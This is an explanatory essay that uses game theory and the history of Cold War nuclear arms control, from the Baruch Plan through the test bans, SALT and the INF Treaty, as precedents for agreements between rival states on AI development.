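# Arms control, ozone and climate agreements between rival states as precedents for AI

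## What makes a hazard shared, and why rivals may still fail to agree

A shared hazard is a danger to several states that none of them can remove alone. Examples include nuclear war, global warming from greenhouse gases, and the loss of the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet radiation. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to limit such dangers by agreement, sometimes with their worst enemies. People who fear the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now study those attempts as precedents.

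Friendship between governments is a poor guide to which attempts at agreement worked. In his *American University Commencement* address of June 1963, President Kennedy said that Americans found communism "profoundly repugnant" and announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban. By 25 July the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. That treaty helped open the way to decades of negotiation over the American and Soviet nuclear stockpiles, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. The climate talks of the 1990s and after included many states that traded freely with one another, some of them military allies, yet the talks stalled repeatedly over who should cut emissions and by how much.

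### Ideology and development goals

Distinguishing two kinds of disagreement partly explains why some rivals reach agreements and others do not. Ideological opponents disagree about how a society should be ruled. States with opposed development goals disagree about what they want, such as growth, energy or technical capacity, from the activity a treaty would limit. States can have either disagreement without the other. Two democracies may quarrel over coal if only one of them depends on it, while a communist state and a capitalist state may both conclude that they would lose little by ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

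Kennedy argued that even the most hostile nations keep treaty obligations that serve their own interest, and only those, so his case for a treaty did not depend on any change in Soviet beliefs. He also pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union were both spending huge sums on weapons, money that could have gone to fighting poverty and disease. Restraint in armaments could therefore free resources for other goals. For a country whose power stations burn coal, however, restraint sets back other goals, at least until it has another source of power.

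In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union declared in their Basic Principles, a text in United Nations records, that differences in ideology and social systems were no obstacle to normal relations. *Superpower Diplomacy*, in American Foreign Relations, harshly criticizes the declaration, saying that the Soviets drafted it, the Americans accepted it almost unchanged, and it glossed over the conflicting interests at the heart of the rivalry. Both accounts can be right, because rivals can set ideology aside and still want incompatible things.

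Ideology still plays some part in the calculation. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that a state that trusts a rival who then cheats can ultimately lose its sovereignty, and that this loss is worse the further apart the two sides' values are. Development goals mostly affect how much a state gives up by holding back at all. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these two losses separately.

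### Temptation and fear

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the one below in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker gave the "prisoner's dilemma" its name, which comes from his story of two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. In this version, two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff, then B's.

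| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both showing restraint. Trust does not help, because even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets more by racing.

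Jervis found this style of reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Britain and Russia both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side might build.

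The stag hunt comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, and a state that expects restraint from its rival has no reason to race. But if A expects B to race, A should race too, because racing then earns 1 and restraint earns 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore each sustain themselves. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint earns A an average of 5*p*, and racing earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 1. Restraint is better only when *p* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for restraint and 4*p* + 1 for racing, so racing is better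 whatever the value of *p*.

Fear alone can prevent cooperation in the stag hunt, even if neither side thinks the other is malicious. If the payoff for restraining oneself alone falls from 0 to −10, to represent conquest, A must be about 85 per cent sure that B will show restraint before restraint is A's better choice, although neither side has gained any new reason to cheat. Jervis gave the example of a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing that day, and who may therefore chase the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions. He also listed ordinary reasons for doubt: the other side may misunderstand the situation or distrust a third party, and leaders who sincerely want the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. Voicing such suspicions makes everyone else more likely to defect.

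Much of the argument about an AI race is over which of these tables applies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They first model the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4 for a lone racer, 3 each for mutual restraint and 2 each for mutual racing. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because haste raises catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because the winner may not dominate the losers. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces exactly the stag hunt above. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) also conclude that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to the racers that it is a trust problem.

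These numbers are judgements, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on their order. Restraint ranks above lone racing only because of their last step, before which the two are tied at 3. A government convinced that the winner will dominate everyone else would again rank lone racing highest, which would return it to the first table. One technology may also involve both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

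Both tables assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Kenneth Oye (1985) warned scholars to check this assumption before relying on it. If even one party prefers the race, the result is what he called deadlock, and there is no common interest for a treaty to serve. At the other extreme is harmony, where no state gains by cheating and all would behave well without an agreement. Precedents can mislead in either case, because a failed negotiation may have included a state that never wanted limits, and a treaty with perfect compliance may have banned only what its parties had already finished doing.

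### Free riding and relative gains

When many states are involved, each is tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining itself. Economists study this with the public goods game, in which each player may contribute to a common pot that the organiser multiplies and shares out equally. Suppose there are ten states, each can contribute 1, and the multiplier is 3. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 and is 2 better off. If one state withholds its contribution while the other nine contribute, it still receives 2.7 and has given up nothing, so it is 2.7 better off. Every other state has the same incentive to withhold. With only two states and the same multiplier, a state no longer gains by withholding, because each contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the state that made it.

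*Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that cooperation in repeated experiments with such games starts reasonably well and then collapses as free riding spreads. Cooperation became stable when players could pay to punish individual free riders, but after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished, the net gain was small and appeared only after many rounds. States have no referee to organise such punishment, and those that carry it out bear the burden while all the others share the benefit.

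A free rider on climate need not wish anyone harm, but in an arms race the cheat's gain is itself the other side's loss. A state may therefore care about relative gains, meaning whether it gains more than its rival, as well as whether it gains at all. If each government in the earlier stag hunt subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint falls from 5 to 2.5, while racing alone is still worth 3 because the rival gets nothing. Mutual racing is worth 0.5 and lone restraint −1.5. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although the only change is how much each side minds the other's success. This happens once each government counts every point of its rival's gain as a loss of more than 0.4 to itself.

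*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A "winner's advantage", from 0 to 1, measures what the loser of the race forfeits, and at 1 the winner takes all. This is not quite the same as minding a rival's success, but it has a similar effect. In the model, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become stable. A race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level.

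### Checking and keeping an agreement

No court or police force can punish a great power for breaking an agreement, so agreements between great powers have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to keep them. Repetition can make an agreement self-enforcing, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both states restrain themselves until one cheats, then race forever. With the payoffs in the first table, a state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if a state values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

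This works only if the other side notices. Verification is how parties check that others comply, and its speed matters as much as its accuracy. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice, and the weight that a state must place on the next round rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. In a stag hunt, verification alone may be enough, since the parties lack only assurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, a discovered breach must also have consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accordingly distinguish verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. They add that inspection can expose secrets unrelated to compliance, which gives even an honest state a reason to resist it.

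Oye listed further obstacles. The parties may disagree about what counts as a breach, as happened with the Basic Principles of 1972. Domestic interests may also prevent a government from reciprocating. Repetition supports cooperation only if later rounds resemble the present one. A surprise attack can end the interaction, and a technological lead that let its owner dominate everyone else would too.

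Perfect verification is not always necessary. Jervis thought the best position was one in which a state loses little if its rival cheats but suffers badly in the long run if the whole arrangement breaks down. Such a state can wait for clear evidence of cheating, whereas a state that could be destroyed by a single hidden violation has to act on rumours.

### Features for comparing the cases

Arms control, ozone and climate differ in six features that affect these payoffs.

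| Feature | Question for each case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | How many states must hold back before the danger shrinks? | Larger numbers invite free riding |
| Visibility of harm | Can governments see the damage in time to act? | Harm that nobody sees makes racing look cheap |
| Cost of restraint | What growth, energy or security does a state give up? | A high cost strengthens temptation |
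| Substitutes | Can something else do the same job? | A good substitute weakens temptation |
| Verifiability | Can others detect a breach soon enough to respond? | Late detection feeds both fear and cheating |
| Who gains from the activity | Do the benefits go to armed forces, firms or whole populations? | Those who benefit can block limits at home |

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, argues that arms control was easier in the Cold War because there were only two great powers. The danger of nuclear weapons was also much more visible than that of carbon emissions. The world had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities before anyone negotiated over the weapons. The effects of carbon emissions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, often show only after a state has made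 its choice, so the state cannot use them to judge how close the danger is.

How much a state gives up by restraining an activity can also change as the activity grows. Another text in the BlueDot Impact collection, on the early years of nuclear technology, argues that further weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably strike back after an attack. Accepting a limit then sacrifices less security. The text identifies no similar point for AI.

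How hard a government must fight at home for an agreement depends on who gains from the activity it would limit. Oye noted that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has made a matching concession. Jervis expected cooperation to be especially difficult where a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake, and easier where pressing domestic needs compete for the money. Some beneficiaries may support limits, however, such as a firm that already sells a substitute for the old product.

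## 1945–1962: Atomic control fails over who gives way first

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to look for ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union had already begun a crash programme to build one. Any agreement would have to settle which of them accepted limits first, and neither was willing to do so before its rival had accepted comparable ones.

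### The American plan

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the problem of atomic control to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which consulted a board chaired by David Lilienthal. The board's best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, a leading physicist of the wartime bomb project. In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

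The consultants did not think inspection alone could work. Uranium mines and reactors can serve power stations or bombs, so an inspector visiting a national plant would have to work out what its owner intended. They proposed taking the dangerous work away from states and giving it to a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material, and would do its own research on atomic explosives. A state caught running such a plant would be in breach whatever it said the plant was for.

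They also planned for the Authority's collapse. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early atomic diplomacy written partly for its lessons on artificial intelligence, reports that the Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement broke down.

The plan would have let states keep their own power stations, run on "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel mixed with another isotope to make it useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could remove the added isotope, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs and what would happen to the ones it had.

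President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch kept the Authority but left most mining and refining to private industry, and he added penalties for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to shield itself. He reasoned that a country starting from scratch would need several years to build a bomb, but a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

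Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was a distraction because, if a great power broke the treaty, a veto in the Security Council could not stop the others from going to war. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he had little room to give way on it.

Baruch's timetable mattered more. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a control system was working effectively and punishments for violations were in place. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

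### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, says states would outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. The Security Council would oversee the agreement, and its permanent members would keep their veto. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

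*Atomic Energy Control*, another press report, records that in July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee security. The Soviet position then softened somewhat. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, shows that one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers had warned Moscow that it looked opposed to all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

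In March 1947, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko still wanted the United States to destroy its bombs and stop production before anyone signed a treaty on control.

US Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, a critic of Baruch, compared the negotiation to a card game. In a letter that Zaidi and Dafoe quote, he wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking Moscow to show both, and would then decide whether to keep playing. By that point the Americans, who had bombs, factories, long-range aircraft and bases around the world, would have given up almost nothing.

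The stag hunt gives a rough idea of how much the state that goes first must trust its rival. The earlier payoffs were 5 for mutual restraint, 1 for a race and −10 for restraint that the rival does not match. If the first state thinks its rival will complete the bargain with probability *q*, its expected payoff from restraint is 5*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is better than racing only when *q* is above 11/15, or about 73 per cent. The state that goes second does not take this risk, because it has already seen what the other did. Moscow would have taken the risk under Baruch's proposed order, and Washington would have taken it under Gromyko's.

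The two sides might have shared the risk by taking small, matched steps. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a plan that allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But the two sides' concessions could not be divided into equal steps. A government can stop destroying its bombs halfway, but it cannot take back a map of its uranium deposits once it has handed it over. American knowledge would be just as hard to take back, and Oppenheimer and the other consultants conceded that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb.

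On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. By early 1947 it had no prospect of adoption, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a history by the US Department of Energy. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

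### Why the talks failed

The communist system hindered agreement more directly through its secrecy than through American objections to its ideology. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, at one point wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its politics in return for cooperation on the bomb, but he had dropped the idea by September 1945, partly because the bomb itself now worried him more. Stalin, however, did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that openness could have threatened the stability of his regime.

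Soviet secrecy also had a military purpose. Inspectors who found Soviet atomic plants would have given the United States a list of targets, which some Americans openly wanted. Several generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given Washington enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. A democratic Soviet Union in the same weak position would have had some of the same reasons to refuse inspection.

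Another explanation is that Stalin had already decided to get his own bomb. He launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945, and Holloway warns against taking his attention to the talks as a sign that he wanted an agreement, since he also wanted to keep the United States from gaining any political advantage from its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. If so, the two governments were in what Kenneth Oye called deadlock, and changing the order of the steps would not have produced an agreement.

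A recollection four decades old is not conclusive, though, and Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin's determination was partly a response to the American position, which is well documented. Many officials in Washington thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for the armies they were bringing home from Europe. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a weaker one. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and from then on both governments used the negotiations mainly for propaganda.

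American confidence rested on a bad forecast. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to catch up. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned much more accurately in September 1944 that other countries might do so within four. Groves controlled the secret information and could dismiss his critics as ignorant. The United States also had fewer bombs than most people in government knew. It had about seven in January 1946, when one group of military planners assumed 196. The American lead would last only a few years, so it was worth less in negotiations than Washington believed, and its value fell as the talks went on.

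Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result, and that it would have taken something larger, such as Stalin's early death, a Soviet Union content with second place, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know far more about the American side. Still, the evidence supports their conclusion more than the view that a cleverer timetable would have saved the plan. Neither side could yield on the order of steps, and this was so hard to settle because the two were so unequal and neither much wanted the final bargain. Governments later argued over who should act first on climate too, though the stakes were quite different.

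### A moratorium without a treaty

The next serious attempt had a much narrower aim, a ban on nuclear tests. By the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had hydrogen bombs, and fallout from tests in the atmosphere alarmed people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just completed a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the others did. The United States and Britain kept testing until they had finished their own series, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and from early November none of the three tested for almost three years.

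The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing within days of one another, so none had to hold back alone for long, and each could resume whenever it liked. Atmospheric tests were fairly easy to detect because large explosions leave radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but underground tests were harder. In the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs had agreed that a network of about 180 control posts could detect all but small explosions. Soon afterwards, new American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Americans asked for more inspections on Soviet soil, Soviet negotiators treated inspection as a cover for spying, and the two sides resumed their dispute over the veto, now by arguing over who would run the control organisation.

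No treaty bound the governments to the moratorium, so it would last only as long as each wished to continue it. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but it did not. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks. In October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

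Other governments detected the Soviet tests at once but had missed the preparations, which must have taken months and continued while Soviet diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. A state that prepares in secret can gain a head start by breaking a moratorium, even if its rivals detect the first explosion immediately. Kennedy drew this lesson publicly and became wary of another ban that rested only on promises.

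### A common interest between enemies

Also in 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which changed what many specialists thought such agreements were for. Baruch had tried to abolish a weapon, but Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. Reducing the number of weapons might or might not serve those aims.

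Their argument starts from the danger of a war that neither side wants. If each side's bombers sit unprotected on open airfields, whoever strikes first can destroy the other's. A false alarm then puts both governments under pressure to attack before they lose the means to reply, and each knows that the other feels the same pressure. Both would be safer if both had forces that could survive a first strike, because each could then wait to find out whether the alarm was real. An American general could therefore have a selfish reason to want Soviet missiles well protected.

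Rival states can cooperate in this way without being friends, and sometimes without a treaty. Schelling and Halperin counted informal understandings as arms control, along with restraint that each side keeps up only while the other does. They also saw a reason to be careful about disarmament, since a few hidden missiles change little when two states have hundreds of protected ones each, but a few hidden bombs could be decisive when both have agreed to have none. Total abolition, which both sides proposed in 1946, therefore needs the strictest verification.

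The Baruch talks illustrate a limit of the argument. Two enemies may both want to avoid accidental war but care more about the advantage each hopes to gain. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 made the danger of such a war much harder to discount.

American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and Kennedy announced a naval blockade. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over the island and killed its pilot. The same day American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and either leader might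 have had to decide on war in less time than that.

Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled that Kennedy had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of returning to disarmament and a test ban before the end of October 1962, and in 1963 they agreed on a direct communications link and a partial test ban. Neither government had changed its ideology or given up its ambitions during the two-week crisis. But fear also encouraged an arms build-up. A senior Soviet diplomat reportedly told an American counterpart that his country would never let itself be caught in such a position again, and the Soviet Union went on to build long-range missiles in large numbers.

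## 1963–2026: How American–Soviet arms control worked and how it ended

In the thirty years after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow went from agreeing on a communications line to agreeing to destroy whole classes of missile. The first agreements required few concessions from either side. The scope of later agreements depended mostly on what each government could learn about the other's weapons, and until the late 1980s it had to learn this from outside the other's borders.

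### Agreements that limited no weapons

On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet delegates in Geneva agreed to link their capitals by transatlantic cable, with a radio circuit as a second route. The "hotline" carried typed messages, not speech. According to the commentary in a 2021 reprint of the *Memorandum of Understanding* that set up the hotline, the United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again in the 1973 war and modernised it three times.

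The United States and the Soviet Union added two agreements of the same kind in the early 1970s. In September 1971 each promised to tell the other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of test missiles flying beyond its own territory towards the other. The May 1972 agreement covered their navies, whose ships and aircraft had been harassing one another and sometimes colliding. The navies agreed to keep their distance, stop mock attacks and meet every year to review complaints.

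Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, because they lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side can do. They need almost no verification, because neither side gives up a weapon and so has little to gain by cheating, and a captain who breaks the rules at sea does so in full view of the other navy. Both sides kept building missiles, which these measures allowed.

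### A test ban without inspectors

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 such tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A later American government study tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

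Kennedy wanted to ban all tests, including those underground. Underground explosions were still hard to tell from earthquakes, so his government insisted on sending inspectors to look at suspicious sites. The two governments were then left arguing over the number of inspections a year. The Americans first talked of 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later lowered this to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Khrushchev usually offered three and for a time offered none.

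The two sides even disagreed about what the Americans had offered. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted an American "offer" of two to four inspections, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, denied having made it. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, with only two of them in areas that rarely had earthquakes. The conversations had been informal and held without an interpreter, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the talks.

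Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a way around the problem by considering where Soviet earthquakes happened. He pointed out in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three quarters of them were in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with few military secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union and 10 more in the Kuriles alone. That averaged five a year, but Khrushchev could have said that he had held to three a year for the country as a whole.

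Probably no formula would have worked. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered before. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. A handful of visits could have revealed this weakness as well as twenty, so his objection was not really to the number.

The negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty and finished it in ten days. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. It also banned peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests without further controls, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The Americans had wanted to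 allow peaceful explosions but gave way in return for a clause that let a party withdraw.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did a great deal for public health but much less to slow the arms race. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on condition that the government kept testing underground and improved its ability to detect tests. Preparations for larger underground tests began the same month that the American, British and Soviet governments signed, and Burr and Montford argue that the treaty made such tests routine. The signatories gave up little because they could test underground instead. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

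### Keeping other states out

Concern about a nuclear-armed China was part of the reason for the test ban. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and China worried him most. The Soviet Union was more afraid of a nuclear-armed West Germany. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that their governments need not agree on which new nuclear power would be worse, since both would be better off if there were none.

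The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned that common interest into law. States that had already tested a nuclear weapon agreed not to help others get one, and the rest agreed not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

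Neither superpower had to give up any weapons, so most of the restraint fell on other countries. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that Brazil called the draft treaty an affront to its sovereignty, Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option, and India worried about China. American and Soviet officials came to see one another as partners in this work. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, they shared intelligence and backed each other so often that other governments complained of "superpower collusion".

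Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carl Robichaud, writing in the magazine Asterisk, compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. After India tested a device in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow, and most never did. Robichaud gives much of the credit to later export controls, the threat of sanctions, and the protection each superpower offered allies that did not build nuclear weapons. Those measures also needed the cooperation of both superpowers, since either could have armed its allies with nuclear weapons.

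### Counting silos from space

By 1969, when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began, the two arsenals were much closer to equal than they had been in 1946 or 1962. The United States had stopped adding long-range missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based ones a year and went from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks, according to FAS's *SALT 1*. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The first, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

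| SALT I limits | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land, built or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launch tubes on submarines at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Launch tubes allowed if older launchers are scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement gave the Soviet Union higher limits, but it left out bombers, in which the United States was ahead. It also left out a new American technology that let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Neither government had to go first, because both agreed to observe the limits from the day they signed, without waiting for ratification. A freeze could not have settled the matter between Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, because only the United States had nuclear weapons then.

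Each side would check the other by "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and sensors. The *Interim Agreement* (2021 reprint) forbids either party to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, although neither had to change its existing building practices. Officials could ask about suspicious photographs through a joint commission.

Missile silos were well suited to verification by satellite. A silo is a large hole in the ground that takes many months to build and cannot move, so a satellite that passes over often enough will find it. Photographs show how many silos there are and roughly how big they are, but not the design of the missiles, the accuracy of their guidance or the state of the troops. American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union, so accepting them gave the United States little new information, and the Soviets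 did not have to admit foreign inspectors.

The negotiators therefore set limits on things that satellite cameras could see, and wrote rules to keep those things visible. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent when modernising it, because a much bigger silo might hold a much bigger missile. The Americans also wanted to ban missiles on trucks, because satellites could lose track of them. The Soviet side refused, and the Americans withdrew the proposal and recorded their objection.

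The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences. This follows from Schelling and Halperin's argument about surprise attack. If one state could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left, the victim would know this in advance and would build more missiles or fire early. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Both populations stayed exposed, so neither government could expect to survive a war it had started.

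The ABM Treaty also saved money. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, credits it with preventing a costly and useless race in defences, and adds that agreement was easier because both sides doubted the systems were worth their price. Kissinger's office, in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), expected critics to complain that the treaty left America with two defences that nobody wanted. The United States never built the defence around Washington, and it closed the one in North Dakota in 1976, within months of finishing it. To some extent, then, the two governments had agreed to give up something neither valued highly.

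A second round of talks produced SALT II in 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, with a sublimit of 1,320 that applied mainly to missiles with several warheads. The Soviet delegation provided official figures for its strategic forces for the first time. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States never ratified the treaty, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes that Presidents Carter and Reagan both undertook to comply as long as Moscow did. Reagan dropped that commitment in 1986. For about seven years, the limits had depended only on each side's preference for keeping them, much as in the repeated game.

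### Letting inspectors in

The missiles that most frightened Europe in the 1980s were small and travelled on trucks, which made them hard to monitor by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 of them and the Soviet Union 1,846.

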